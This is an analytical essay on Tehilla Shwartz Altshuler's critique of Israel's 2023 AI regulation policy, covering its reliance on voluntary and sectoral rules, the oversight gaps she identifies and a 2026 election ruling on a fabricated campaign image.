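# Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler's critique of Israel's national AI policy

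## What Israel's AI policy says and why the government chose it

Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler is an Israeli scholar of technology law who heads the programme on democracy in the digital age at the Israel Democracy Institute (IDI), a research institute in Jerusalem. She and the lawyer Amir Cahane wrote *Human, Machine, State* (title translated from Hebrew), a 2023 book on AI regulation. She argues that Israel's AI policy relies too much on voluntary principles and on rules that each field's regulator makes separately.

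Horizontal regulation is one set of binding rules that covers AI in every sector, as privacy law covers every kind of business. Under sectoral regulation, each field's regulator makes its own rules, so the banking supervisor makes them for banks and the health ministry for hospitals. Soft regulation consists of non-binding tools, such as ethical principles, guidance and voluntary standards. Sectoral rules need not be soft, since a banking supervisor can issue binding orders. The Israeli government chose both sectoral rules and soft tools, but some of its reasons support only one of these choices.

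### From Decision 212 to the 2023 policy

The policy grew out of an economic programme. On 1 August 2021 the government passed Decision 212, which aimed to promote innovation, speed the growth of high-tech and strengthen Israel's technological lead. Among other things, the government told the minister of innovation, science and technology to lead AI policy on regulation, data, ethics and the use of AI in civilian public services. She was to consider internationally accepted principles, such as those the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, issued in 2019. The government allotted 550 million shekels, about $146 million, to the programme's first phase, according to the Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Israel's New AI Policy*.

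Orit Farkash-Hacohen, the minister of innovation, science and technology, opened a draft policy for public comment on 30 October 2022. The draft, *מדיניות רגולציה ואתיקה בתחום הבינה המלאכותית בישראל* ("Regulation and Ethics Policy in the Field of Artificial Intelligence in Israel"), combined a short statement of principles with a professional annex of about a hundred pages, which her ministry wrote with the Ministry of Justice. The ministry later gave the publication date as 17 November, apparently the date of its English announcement. Shwartz Altshuler, Cahane, Gadi Perl and Ori Freiman filed their objections on 24 December in *חוות דעת למשרד המדע בנושא בינה מלאכותית* ("Opinion for the Ministry of Science on Artificial Intelligence").

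A new government took office days later. In February 2023 it passed Decision 173, which provided up to 500 million shekels in additional funding for 2023 to 2026 and required the ministry to set up a knowledge and coordination centre for AI.

Sources give three dates for the final 2023 policy because it came out in steps. Ofir Akunis, the new innovation minister, endorsed it on 13 December 2023, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The two ministries announced and published it on 17 December, according to DataGuidance's legal news item *Israel*. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, dates its copy of the ministry's *Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) 18 December and labels the policy "enacted".

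The policy began with a minister's authority, not the whole government's. In the ministry's announcement, which the science site Hayadan republished as *Israel adopts international principles for innovation and responsible use of artificial intelligence*, Akunis adopted the conclusions himself and promised to seek a government decision. *ההיערכות הלאומית בתחום הבינה המלאכותית* (2024) ("National Preparedness in Artificial Intelligence"), a report by the State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor, records that the cabinet had still not approved the principles when the audit ended in March 2024.

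### What the policy contains

The policy's full text is in Hebrew. The ministry's English version, *Responsible Innovation* (2023), mainly summarizes the recommendations. The Legal 500's guide for lawyers, *Israel Artificial Intelligence* (2024), refers readers to the official copy on the government's website.

Officials identify seven problems with AI in the private sector: discrimination, missing human oversight, decisions that nobody can explain, hidden use of AI, unsafe or insecure systems, unclear liability and harm to privacy. They answer with six ethical principles:

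- AI should promote growth, sustainable development and Israeli leadership in innovation.
- Developers and users should respect the rule of law, fundamental rights, human dignity and privacy.
- They should take account of the risk of bias and discrimination.
- Where possible, people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, or when one is helping to decide about them, and should get an explanation they can understand.
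- Developers and users should take suitable steps to keep systems reliable, secure and safe.
- They should answer for the proper working of their systems.

The Israel Tech Policy Institute fairly remarks that the growth principle is more of a goal than an ethical rule. All six principles are adapted from the OECD's list. Companies, charities and international bodies had written dozens of such lists by 2022, and the ministry preferred the OECD's because governments with different legal systems had agreed on it. The ministry chose not to make the principles legally binding on companies or regulators, and it did not intend them as an aid to interpreting the law.

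A separate set of guidelines tells regulators how to make rules. Each regulator should first ask whether its field has a concrete need for them and, if so, fit them to the risk. The drafters contrast a system that suggests a film with one that makes a medical diagnosis or a credit decision, and accept that two uses within the same field may need different treatment. Regulators should also stay close to the rules of leading countries and international organisations, consult industry, academics and civil society, and introduce rules in small steps.

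One such step is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a regulator lifts some of a company's legal duties and watches the results. In the 2022 draft, officials also describe a "reverse sandbox" for fields that have no rules yet. The company accepts temporary conditions, and in return the regulator holds off on stricter, more permanent ones.

The policy says regulators should prefer soft tools, such as self-regulation, where these are enough. Its drafters concede that self-regulation may protect rights less well than law, that it may go unenforced, and that large firms may write standards that keep smaller rivals out. They think it is best suited to cases where the regulator trusts the firms and the risks are limited, and they advise more caution as the danger grows.

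The ministry also proposed an AI Policy Coordination Center to advise regulators, prevent overlapping or contradictory rules, represent Israel in international forums and keep the policy up to date. IAPP notes that the center would have no power to decide or enforce anything. Enforcement stays with the existing regulators, under the powers they already hold. The policy applies to the private sector. The ministry left the government's own use of AI to a separate policy, which was still in preparation in 2023.

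### How it would work for a bank loan

One of the ministry's examples is credit scoring, where a bank uses a model to decide who may borrow. Under the scheme, the banking supervisor would first find out which banks use such models and for what, then weigh the risks. The drafters describe one such risk: a model that is not given an applicant's ethnicity may still learn to use the postcode as a proxy for it. Existing privacy, consumer and banking law covers part of the problem, so the supervisor would look for gaps in that law and at how regulators abroad have dealt with them.

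The supervisor would then choose a regulatory tool. It might start with guidance asking banks to test their models for bias, tell applicants that a model was used in the decision, and explain refusals. The drafters take three options for the explanation from the OECD: list the main factors in order of importance, name the deciding factor, or show why two similar applicants got different answers. The coordination centre would check that the guidance is consistent with the work of the insurance and privacy regulators. If banks ignored the guidance, the supervisor could issue a binding rule, within the limits of its powers.

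An applicant who suspected discrimination could not rely on the ethical principles in court. She would need a claim under existing law, or under a binding rule if the supervisor had made one by then. The ministry left the supervisor to decide when to make such a rule, so how well the policy protects her depends on how soon that happens.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

The law firm AYR told clients in *A final version has been published of the Israeli Government's document* (2023) that the final text keeps the draft's principles and makes "concrete and important additions". A comparison of the two versions supports this.

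| | 2022 draft | 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Private sector, according to the annex's executive summary | Private sector, in a section of its own that reserves government use for a separate policy |
| General AI law | Not "at this stage"; the position may change as the field matures | Sectoral rules preferred; officials should reassess the need for a general law periodically |
| Choice of tools | Soft tools and sandboxes in suitable cases | The same |
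| Lead ministry | Innovation ministry, with help from the Justice Ministry | Innovation ministry, in collaboration with the Justice Ministry |
| Coordination | A centre in the innovation ministry, a regulators' forum and a public forum | The same, plus a steering committee drawn from seven public bodies and a request for a sufficient budget |

The largest change is in coordination, which the innovation ministry had led largely alone. The steering committee would include the finance and justice ministries, the Privacy Protection Authority and others, though a senior innovation ministry official would still chair it. The ministry also promised future work on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. This is unsurprising, since OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the draft came out. But the promise is thin given that foundation models are the hardest kind of AI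 to assign to any one regulator, since the same model can serve banks, schools and clinics.

The final policy is slightly more open to a general AI law than the draft was. The draft acknowledged that the policy might change. The final text calls for recurring reviews of whether a general law is needed, because some problems are common to several sectors. The English text does not specify how often to hold these reviews or how to decide when such a law is needed.

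### The government's case

The ministry's main argument in the 2022 draft is that AI is too varied for one law. Medicine, transport, finance, farming and education all use the same family of techniques, and a rule that suits a diagnostic tool may make no sense for a tractor. A general law would still have to deal with each use separately, so it would save less work than it appears to. It would also take years to pass. The ministry feared that by then the law might no longer meet the needs that prompted it, and that it would be based on an outdated understanding of the technology. It preferred to spend the time learning how Israeli firms use AI.

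The drafters also argued from the expertise of existing regulators. A health regulator knows what a dangerous device looks like, and a banking supervisor knows how lenders behave. The drafters' main precedent was Britain, whose government had recently published a draft policy that gave existing regulators shared principles to apply themselves. They also cited the United States, Japan and Singapore as leading countries without a single AI law covering all sectors. Researchers who had studied AI in financial services for the government had reached the same view. They concluded that uniform principles would do more harm than good "at this stage," a qualifier the drafters also used.

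The economy was another reason for the policy. High-tech produced 18% of Israel's GDP and half of its exports, according to figures IAPP cites from the Israel Innovation Authority, the state agency that funds industrial research. The home market is small, and Israeli firms build mostly for foreign ones. Rules unique to Israel could burden exporters, who must meet foreign rules anyway, and could lead foreign suppliers to avoid the Israeli market. Meir Levin, the deputy attorney general for economic law, made the same point in the announcement of the 2023 policy, which Hayadan carried. He argued for gradual steps in line with other countries, so that the law would not keep new services from the Israeli public or hold back Israeli industry.

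The drafters acknowledged that many of AI's basic problems are the same in every field, and that separate regulators may produce gaps, contradictions and uncertainty. They intended the coordination centre to remedy this.

This is a serious case, but its arguments do not all support the same conclusion. Variety and expertise are good reasons to let a banking supervisor write the rules for banks, but not to make those rules voluntary. The worry that statutes become outdated is a reason to use binding regulations that a minister or regulator can amend quickly, and the drafters recommended these over primary legislation where the law permits. The case for soft tools rests mainly on uncertainty about the technology and fear of burdening industry.

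The drafters observed that a young technology is easy to regulate but hard to understand, while a mature one is easier to understand but may be hard to regulate because the market has already settled around it. The words "at this stage" make the policy reasonable as a temporary position, but given the risk of waiting too long, it relies heavily on somebody noticing when that stage has ended.

### Whether the government kept to it

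In a November 2024 report, the State Comptroller pressed the government to act but did not reject the policy's central choice. He praised the ministry's work on a knowledge centre but warned that Israel had fallen behind the European Union, which already had a law. He urged the two ministries to update the principles and bring them to the cabinet. He also urged them to consider either legislation on the European model or sectoral rules like those in the United States and Britain, and would accept either as long as Israel adopted one.

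The Israel Innovation Authority published a status report, *התוכנית הלאומית לבינה מלאכותית* (2025) ("The National AI Program"), in April 2025, five months before the cabinet approved a National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office. The report opens with one chapter on how AI is changing the world and another on the race to invest in it. Concern about Israel's place in that race had also shaped Decision 212 and the 2023 policy. The emphasis on investment is consistent with a government still wary of burdening its industry, but it is only indirect evidence about regulation.

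In finance, officials did follow the sectoral plan. Building on Decision 173, Israel's inter-ministerial team on AI in the financial sector set out to study the technology's benefits and its risks, such as discrimination and manipulation. The OECD's online catalogue of national policies describes an Israeli financial initiative that favours flexible, sector-specific rules, and a guide that teaches regulators how to run sandboxes. The catalogue lists the 2023 policy under its Hebrew title, *עקרונות, מדיניות, רגולציה ואתיקה בתחום הבינה המלאכותית 2023*. To cover this one sector, the justice and finance ministries had to work with the banking supervisor, the securities authority, the competition authority and the regulator of insurance and savings on the team.

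## Why she thinks voluntary and sector-by-sector rules are not enough

In the 2022 opinion, Shwartz Altshuler, Cahane, Perl and Freiman congratulated the ministry on its draft, which they called the Israeli government's first comprehensive treatment of AI. They praised the depth of its survey and were glad that officials had recognised the need to regulate AI. They said little about the six ethical principles, having written about such principles elsewhere. Their main criticism of the plan for regulation was that the ministry settled for soft regulation when it should have been preparing for legislation.

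They wrote that the debate over AI ethics had helped to identify the technology's risks, but that leading countries had since moved on to proposing laws, and that a document of principles published at the end of 2022 would leave Israel behind. They cited the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) as a sign that even governments without binding rules saw a need for firm protection. This is an awkward example because the Blueprint was itself non-binding, as they acknowledged later in the opinion.

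The opinion also describes the ministry as wanting only soft, ethical regulation. This is a little unfair, because the policy lets each regulator issue binding rules within its powers. Still, a regulator told to prefer soft tools may be slow to issue binding rules, and most of the opinion's arguments concern what happens before it does.

### Relying on companies' goodwill

Companies have their own reasons to follow some ethical principles. Reliability and security benefit managers, investors and engineers, because a product that crashes or leaks data loses customers. The four authors doubted that the same holds for non-discrimination. For example, a company that builds a "black box" credit-scoring system, meaning one where outsiders cannot see how it reaches its results, can use it to sort customers by characteristics that the law forbids it to consider. A voluntary principle does not stop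 a company that finds this profitable, and even a company that accepts the principle has a good deal of freedom to decide what it means.

The drafters had used the same example, apparently to make the opposite point. They argued that industry has a strong incentive to deal with many of AI's risks itself, sometimes strong enough to make state regulation unnecessary. They wrote that makers of self-driving cars want them to be safe, and that developers of credit-decision systems want to be sure their systems will not "discriminate" or "fail" (the Hebrew verb, printed without vowels, can mean either) in a way that would put customers off.

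If it means "fail", there is no disagreement, since everyone accepts that reliable products sell. If it means "discriminate", the drafters were assuming that lenders would avoid a biased model. Some would, for fear of a lawsuit or a scandal, but a lender buys a scoring model to predict who will repay, and a model that uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity may do that well enough. The bias costs the lender little until somebody detects it. In the English version of the 2023 policy, the ministry mentions developers' incentives only under reliability and safety, which is where the opinion's argument would place them.

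The credit example, however, supports a binding duty to test models and explain refusals more than it supports a new ban on discrimination. A lender that sorts customers by forbidden characteristics is already breaking the law, whether or not the ethical principles are binding, but the rejected applicant has no way to find out.

Companies also differ in how much restraint costs them. A large firm can give up one product, while a young one may depend on a single controversial technology. The four authors used facial recognition as an example. In June 2020 IBM left the market over concerns about racial profiling by police, the Guardian reported. Two days later the Washington Post reported that Microsoft would not sell the technology to police, following similar moves by Amazon and IBM. Amazon extended its moratorium in May 2021, according to Reuters. Clearview AI, a smaller company, kept selling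 its face-matching software. In August 2021 BuzzFeed News reported that police in at least 24 countries had used the software.

The opinion gets two details of this story wrong. It lists Apple among the companies that held back, but the press reports it cites concern IBM, Microsoft and Amazon. It also says that about 24 law-enforcement agencies had used Clearview, which understates its own case because BuzzFeed's figure was for countries.

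The episode shows that large sellers can keep their promises while other companies go on selling. It tests the drafters' ideas less directly, because IBM, Microsoft and Amazon each made its own promise, whereas the drafters also considered self-regulation overseen by a regulator, including a version in which the regulator enforces rules written by the industry. They expected companies to take their own codes seriously, knowing that state regulation might follow if the codes failed. That only works if companies believe the threat, and a government makes it less convincing when it announces that it prefers soft tools.

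The Tachlith Institute, an Israeli policy institute, and the Federmann Center, a cyber-security research centre at the Hebrew University, responded jointly to the same draft. They add that small companies and start-ups often make no voluntary commitment to human rights. This matters in Israel because start-ups are among the policy's main beneficiaries.

The four authors' harshest charge is "ethics washing", in which an industry encourages lofty discussion of ethics to delay effective regulation. They feared that a call for voluntary principles could let the state show it had noticed a problem without giving anyone the power to supervise companies or hold them to account. They cited scholars who had described the practice, but no Israeli company that had engaged in it, so this is a warning about incentives. The ministry's annex also does not read like a delaying tactic, since its drafters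 listed the weaknesses of self-regulation themselves. The more likely danger is that officials with a finished set of principles feel less urgency about the next step.

### Sandboxes where there are no rules

A regulatory sandbox offers companies relief from legal duties, but the four authors pointed out that this does little for a company that has none. Unless a law gives rights to the people algorithms make decisions about, and places duties on developers and users, a company gains little by entering a supervised trial, and the regulator loses its chance to experiment.

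Europe's draft AI law, which the drafters cited in favour of sandboxes, fits this reasoning rather well. A company would use the sandbox to check whether its system met the law's requirements, so those requirements would have to exist first.

However, much of the Israeli economy is already heavily regulated. A regulator could exempt a bank, a hospital or a carmaker from many existing duties, with or without an AI law. The objection is stronger in markets that lack a dedicated regulator, such as software for screening job applicants.

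For unregulated markets, the drafters had proposed the reverse sandbox, with its temporary conditions. They thought it would suit AI well because often no earlier regulation deals with the risks to people's rights. But the reverse sandbox also depends on a threat, since a company will accept conditions it could otherwise avoid only if it believes the regulator can impose worse ones. The drafters noted that the regulator would need legal authority for the arrangement, which it is most likely to lack in an unregulated market.

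Sandboxes have been slow to arrive. The national AI programme included them in its first phase in 2021, yet in April 2025 the Israel Innovation Authority still listed setting them up among Israel's main challenges. It wanted them to help remove regulatory barriers in fields with economic potential, which describes ordinary sandboxes, not reverse ones. Sharir and Felber, in *Israel's AI Policy*, a set of slides from the education and justice ministries, also present sandboxes as an opportunity for the country. Ministries may have been slow to set the trials up, so the delay does not prove that companies lacked a reason to join.

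### Who decides on red lines

The opinion gives two reasons for drawing a red line, meaning an outright ban on a use of AI. Some uses gravely harm people's rights. Others rely on technology that is not ready, and those bans can be temporary, ending when the effects are clearer and the expected harm has fallen.

The example of unready technology is emotion recognition, software meant to infer what people feel, for instance from their faces or voices. The four authors considered its risks high, its scientific basis doubtful and its effects on society very uncertain. They pointed to an October 2022 warning from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, that "immature biometric technologies could be discriminating against people".

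Suppose a company sells software that scores job applicants for enthusiasm during a video interview. Under the ministry's principles, the company should consider the risk of bias and take reasonable steps to keep the system reliable. It can run some tests, publish a statement and keep selling the software. But if a face does not reveal enthusiasm, better testing will not make the software work, and the principles still let the company decide whether it should be sold at all.

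The four authors agreed that the principles could inform a debate about bans. One could ask which uses are unreliable, violate equality or fail to put human beings first. But the four went too far in claiming that this debate could not happen unless Israel first declared that it was heading for regulation. The drafters had described Europe's proposed bans in some detail and set out four ways for a regulator to respond to a new technology: block it, let it in freely, apply the old rules or write new ones.

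The policy set out the option of blocking but proposed no ban. Instead, it said each regulator should match its rules to the risks in its own field. This works poorly for emotion recognition, which a company can sell to employers, schools and insurers. An insurance regulator could keep it out of insurance but not out of job interviews. A ban across all these fields needs either a law from the Knesset, Israel's parliament, or coordinated action by several regulators. This is a better argument for legislation than the credit example because here the regulators' powers are limited, as well as their willingness to act.

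Galit Wellner, an adviser to the ministry's forum on AI regulation, shares the concern. In an interview with Calcalist, *The state is responsible for protecting citizens from AI*, she worries about AI crossing red lines and says that "we have almost no tools to prove the harms" it causes, so the state must protect its citizens through regulation. Her view does not commit the ministry. But if she is right about proof, a regulator that requires clear evidence of harm before forbidding anything may take a long time to act.

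### One law or many rulebooks

The four authors thought both models could encourage investment and innovation while protecting rights, and they did not regard sectoral regulation as a mistake. They compared the two models as follows.

| | Horizontal regulation | Sectoral regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every use, business and sector | May leave some uses without a regulator |
| Fit | One general policy for all | Rules and enforcement suited to each field |
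| Certainty | General rules that everyone knows | Clear answers on specific matters |
| Other advantages | More effective enforcement, more public trust | People in the field can take part in making the rules |
| Examples | The EU's draft AI law; a US bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 | New York City's rules on hiring software; Illinois's law on AI in video interviews |

Both American examples of sectoral rules in the opinion are binding. New York City lets employers use algorithms to recommend whom to hire or promote only if the software undergoes an independent audit for bias. Illinois requires employers to tell applicants that AI will help assess their video interviews. They are good evidence that a legislature can protect people in one field without first passing a law that covers every field.

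The authors opposed relying on sectoral regulation alone. Different regulators might make contradictory rules for the same technology. For example, if a company sells the same scoring model to banks and insurers, one regulator might tell it to delete data on applicants' ethnicity while another tells it to keep the data to test for bias. Some uses would fall "between the chairs", a Hebrew idiom for being nobody's responsibility. Public authorities also already differ in how well they understand technology, so without a general law, people who depend on a less expert regulator would keep getting weaker protection.

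They therefore recommended that the legislature combine the two models, with some rules for everyone and others for particular fields. They did not explain which matters each kind of rule should cover, or which should prevail when a general rule and a sectoral one conflict. Without that explanation, the combination could produce some of the contradictions it is supposed to prevent.

The drafters had already conceded the risk of gaps and contradictions. They were relying on the coordination centre to manage that risk, but the centre cannot overrule a regulator.

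The response from the Tachlith Institute and the Federmann Center also predicts too little regulation of some uses and overlapping or even conflicting regulation of others. It expresses particular doubt that sectoral regulators would deal with general-purpose systems, and that an advisory body could impose a common policy on those regulators. Yet it calls the decision against a general law "rational and understandable", because such a law would hold back local industry. It instead proposes a national "regulator of regulators" with authority to bind sectoral regulators and hear complaints about their decisions.

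The two responses are not fully independent, since the opinion also lists the Federmann Center among its affiliations. Still, they show that one can agree with Shwartz Altshuler about the problem and reject her solution. Resolving a contradiction between two regulators requires someone with the power to overrule them. Granting that power probably also takes legislation, but it could be a short law about powers, with no general rules on AI.

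By July 2025, problems similar to the predicted trouble had appeared. In *Draft national AI plan calls for spending NIS 25b*, Globes reported "a very large shortfall" in the government's work on AI policy and regulation. It said that public bodies, including the Privacy Protection Authority, the National Cyber Directorate and the Ministry of Justice, were drafting "different, sometimes contradictory, laws and regulations" without coordinating with one another.

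This only partly supports the forecast. All three bodies work across the whole economy, so none is a sectoral regulator, and the newspaper did not identify any two rules that clash. Its report is good evidence that coordination had failed, but little evidence that banking rules contradict insurance rules. It also counts slightly against the proposed remedy, because bodies with economy-wide responsibilities had contradicted each other too.

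*The soft-law governance of digital ecosystems*, a comparison of the United States and Israel in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, presents Israel more favorably than Shwartz Altshuler does. It describes Israel's soft law as a "coordinated regime" and America's as market-led. Both accounts can be true, since Israel may have more central direction than the United States and still produce contradictory drafts.

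Israel's sectoral regulators seem to have issued few AI rules, and they cannot contradict each other until they have issued some. The law firm Morrison Foerster's list of Israeli AI laws and guidance for companies includes guidance from the Privacy Protection Authority for individuals who use generative AI. But this is only advice, and it comes from another economy-wide body rather than a sectoral regulator. In finance, officials followed the sectoral plan and started with an inter-ministerial study. So far, the warning about gaps looks sounder than the warning about conflicts, though existing law will fill some of the gaps.

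### How far apart the two sides are

The two sides' written positions differ little. The policy's drafters had ruled out a general law only "at this stage". The four authors recommended using soft rules for flexibility until a statute was ready, and objected only to treating them as a goal in themselves. They even accepted that a separate horizontal law might be premature, as long as the government immediately began reviewing its existing laws.

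The two sides differed more over what to do while waiting. The ministry wanted to learn how companies use AI and then ask whether a law was necessary. The four authors wanted it to commit to a law and write it during the pause. They warned that otherwise market forces and court rulings would regulate the field, and not necessarily in the best way.

The opinion also disagreed with the draft about how much was still unknown, arguing that uncertainty had shrunk considerably by the end of 2022. Companies were already selling text and image generators, biometric identification, and medical and psychological aids, and the draft itself described many of the problems. The opinion therefore argued that it was no longer enough to tell regulators, in general terms, to examine whether their rules needed changing.

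This was optimistic about text generators. The four authors filed their opinion less than four weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and a year later the ministry was still promising future work on foundation models. A detailed statute from early 2023 might well have needed rewriting. They had the stronger argument on credit scoring and facial recognition, because both sides could already describe the harms. The uncertainty varied by use, which is a reason to legislate first for the uses that people understand best. Neither side proposed exactly this, although the American hiring laws in the opinion come close.

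The ministry's temporary stage was still in place in April 2025, well over two years after the draft. The Israel Innovation Authority said then that regulatory mechanisms were being built gradually, in line with the 2023 policy. Its summary of the national programme contains no plan for a general law.

In *'Mumbai and Tel Aviv Effect'*, a report on India and Israel for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, Luthra and Shwartz Altshuler (2024) wrote that Israel's final 2023 policy "settles for ethical guidelines", a knowledge centre and a steering committee, and does not call for regulatory intervention. They suggested that decision-makers might lack motivation or suffer from "regulatory lethargy", or that pressure from local technology companies might be pushing both countries towards the American model, despite talk of following Europe. They did not try to establish which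 was correct.

The two concluded that "ethics alone are insufficient" because broad, vague principles can do little to change a market without precise laws. This is nearly the same complaint as in 2022. It is somewhat harsh, since the policy told regulators to consider rules for their own fields and officials to keep reassessing the need for a general law. But the criticism is accurate in that the policy itself placed no new legal duty on any company.

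## Where she finds oversight missing

The policy's drafters left the government's own use of AI to a separate document. Shwartz Altshuler, Cahane, Perl and Freiman thought this was a mistake. They also distrusted exemptions for the security services, wanted a different ministry in charge, and doubted that Israel's privacy and cyber-security law could support rules on AI. In 2026 Shwartz Altshuler took up the use of AI in elections, which the 2022 opinion had mentioned only in passing.

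### The state's own AI

A customer who distrusts a bank's software can try another bank, but a taxpayer cannot choose another tax authority. The four authors gave four reasons for covering the public sector:

- Public bodies already develop, buy and use AI, and their decisions can affect people's dignity, equality and quality of life.
- Private systems create public problems, such as bias, loss of privacy and errors that outsiders cannot trace.
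- Some systems can injure people or damage property, so the state must regulate them in advance, which is itself a public activity.
- Government purchasing shapes the private market, and products built for companies find their way into government.

The points about public problems and physical injury are reasons to regulate companies, which the policy already allowed for. They do little to show that the same document should cover the state. The case for covering the state therefore rests on what public bodies do to people and what they buy.

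The paper lists social benefits, taxation, law enforcement and court proceedings as areas where an AI system could change someone's life. For example, if a welfare office uses a model to choose which claims to investigate, a wrongly flagged claimant may lose income she depends on and may never learn that software was involved.

They cited *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case, as an example of a court using an algorithm to help decide whether to release detainees. The case was actually about sentencing. A judge had considered a commercial risk score whose workings the defendant could not examine, and the state's supreme court allowed it, with warnings. The error does not weaken the argument, since a prison sentence is at least as serious as a decision about release.

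In the ministry's defence, Israeli public bodies, unlike companies, already need legal authority for what they do, and courts can review their decisions. This is a respectable reason to write a separate policy for them, but judicial review helps only people who know there is something to challenge.

The argument about purchasing is the most practical of the four. If the government's computing authority demands bias tests in a tender, a supplier that wants the contract has to build them, and it will probably sell the same product to banks and hospitals afterwards. The state is a big enough customer to influence what suppliers build. The four authors mention the health ministry's use of a chatbot during the pandemic and note that the Israel Innovation Authority can steer private development through its funding. A tender condition binds the supplier by contract without a new statute, so it would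 have suited a ministry reluctant to legislate. Leaving the public sector out meant giving up this tool, or at least postponing it.

### Security exemptions

Israel's privacy law exempts the security authorities from some of its provisions, and other rules are also lenient toward them. The four authors feared that an AI law would make similar allowances, and that tools exempted on security grounds would later spread to civilian use.

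Their evidence came from the pandemic. In 2020 the government used counter-terrorism tracking tools, operated by the Shin Bet security service, to find people who had been near a carrier of the virus. The authors also cited a March 2020 report in the newspaper TheMarker that the health ministry was working with NSO, a spyware company, to score people's chances of infection. They wrote that the temptation to use such scores on the whole population seemed great, but did not claim that officials had done so.

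An exemption lets an agency build a system without the safeguards that civilian bodies must observe. When an emergency comes, the system is ready and its operators are trained, so officials need only describe a health problem as a security problem to use it. The paper specifically warned against this relabelling.

The 2022 opinion called for Israel to adopt at least the bans in Europe's draft AI law, including those on social scoring by public authorities and on police use of real-time biometric identification, such as scanning faces in a crowd. It would allow exceptions only for national security, and only if security authorities used the systems proportionately and when needed.

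This is narrow on paper, but it depends on the meaning of "national security", a term the authors accused officials of stretching. They did not say who outside the security services would check that a use was necessary. Legislation is not a complete answer either, since the Knesset itself authorised the Shin Bet's tracking by statute in July 2020, and the Supreme Court restricted it only in March 2021. The warning seems to me to describe correctly how such tools spread, though one pandemic cannot show how often this happens.

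### Which ministry should lead

The innovation ministry exists to help industry advance, and the four authors thought the draft reflected this. They objected to its emphasis on growth and on making Israel a technological leader. In their view, AI regulation should first protect the people algorithms make decisions about. They therefore asked the government to move the legislation to the Ministry of Justice.

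The worry is that an official whose success depends on an industry's growth has little reason to propose rules that slow it. The authors added that rights and innovation conflict less than the drafters supposed, because clear rules tell entrepreneurs which products to avoid. That is true of some rules, but if it were true of all of them, it would hardly matter which ministry wrote them.

There is a reasonable case for the innovation ministry, which knows the companies and the technology. Lawyers working alone might write duties that engineers cannot carry out. The Justice Ministry had also helped to write the draft, so its views were included. Deputy attorney general Meir Levin's case for gradual steps suggests that the Justice Ministry would not necessarily be stricter. It also has its own conflict of interest over the state's AI, since its lawyers defend public bodies in court.

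Later events weakened the innovation ministry's claim to regulate AI more than the authors' argument did. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the English abstract of the November 2024 audit, records that after the change of government in January 2023 the ministry did not follow the government's decision that it lead the field. It confined itself to particular issues, and its national programme stalled. Neglecting to promote AI doesn't make the ministry a bad regulator, but its commitment to the subject was the main reason for choosing it.

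### The privacy and cyber law underneath

AI systems rely on data, much of it personal, so a weak privacy law also weakens AI rules. The four authors complained that the drafters had treated AI as a "bubble", separate from privacy, cyber security, competition and consumer protection. They argued that Israel could not make progress on AI while ignoring its failure to regulate privacy and cyber security.

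Privacy, security and AI regulation overlap in practice. A company that collects only the data it needs protects its customers' privacy and gives hackers less to steal. If separate officials write the rules for each field, the company may face the same duty three times in different words.

The authors' best example of the weakness was a 2022 proposal. To satisfy the European Union, the Privacy Protection Authority considered imposing special duties on Israeli databases that held information from Europe. Without a wider reform, an Israeli company would have had to protect a French customer's data better than an Israeli's, which the authors thought bordered on the absurd.

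The Knesset has since fixed part of the problem with Amendment 13 to the Protection of Privacy Law, which passed in August 2024 and took effect a year later. The amendment modernised the law's definitions, gave the Authority power to impose substantial fines, and required public bodies and many companies to appoint privacy officers. In April 2025, before the amendment took effect, the Authority published draft guidance on how the law applies to AI. A regulator can now punish a lender that misuses the bank-loan applicant's data.

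The amendment does not give people a general right to contest an automated decision or have a person review it. It also kept special arrangements for security bodies. It improves cyber security mainly where personal data are at stake, so it does less to protect systems such as a factory's controls from attack. The 2022 criticism of privacy law is therefore partly out of date, but the complaint about security exemptions still holds.

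### A fabricated image in an election year

In October 2026, Israel held its first general election since the release of ChatGPT, under some laws much older than the internet. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Israel’s First Elections in the Age of AI*, Shwartz Altshuler pointed out that section 122 of the Knesset Elections Law forbids influencing voters with curses, boycotts and amulets, and asked what the equivalents would be in 2026. She wrote that lawmakers had never defined election interference for the digital age, and that parties sometimes found it convenient to leave it undefined. In *Experts raise red flags over AI’s potential to disrupt Israel’s next election* (Jewish Insider, 2025), she said that most AI campaign tools fell into "a grey area".

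A test came in January, after the leaders of Israel's Arab parties met and agreed to revive their electoral alliance, the Joint List. The official accounts of Likud, the prime minister's party, then posted an image showing two of its rivals, Naftali Bennett and Yair Lapid, alongside those leaders. Neither man had attended the meeting or joined the deal, according to The Jewish Chronicle. The image reached WhatsApp and Telegram groups within minutes.

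Bennett's party complained to the police, and Lapid's campaign wrote to Supreme Court justice Noam Sohlberg, the chair of the Central Elections Committee. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *The Fabricated Bennett/Lapid Image and the New Age of Election Propaganda*, Shwartz Altshuler called these steps largely symbolic. She doubted that the Knesset could still pass a law requiring labels on AI content. Instead, she wanted an urgent rule under section 13 of the Election Propaganda Law, which prohibits unfair interference with another party's campaign. The rule would forbid parties from publishing propaganda that contains any AI-generated portrayal of their rivals.

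Sohlberg dismissed a first petition because Bennett's side had not notified Likud beforehand. He granted a second on 12 February. As the law firm S. Horowitz explains in *Deepfake and Election Campaign Law*, he found that the image breached section 13 because it looked authentic, and he ordered Likud to remove it. He refused to order a correction, partly because it might revive the story. He declined to impose a general duty to label AI content, preferring to let the legislature act first. Israel National News reported that Likud had to pay the petitioners 8,500 shekels in expenses.

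Sohlberg used the section she had recommended, but he applied it to images that deceive voters rather than images made with AI, and his test is the better one. It covers the image of the fake meeting, which nobody had proved was made with AI. An ordinary photo editor might have been used, in which case her rule would not have applied. Her rule would also have covered obvious cartoons. The Forward describes a Likud image of Bennett and Lapid as children in the back of a car driven by Mansour Abbas, who leads one of the Arab parties. It may be nasty, but Sohlberg's test would not cover it because no voter would take it for a photograph of a real event.

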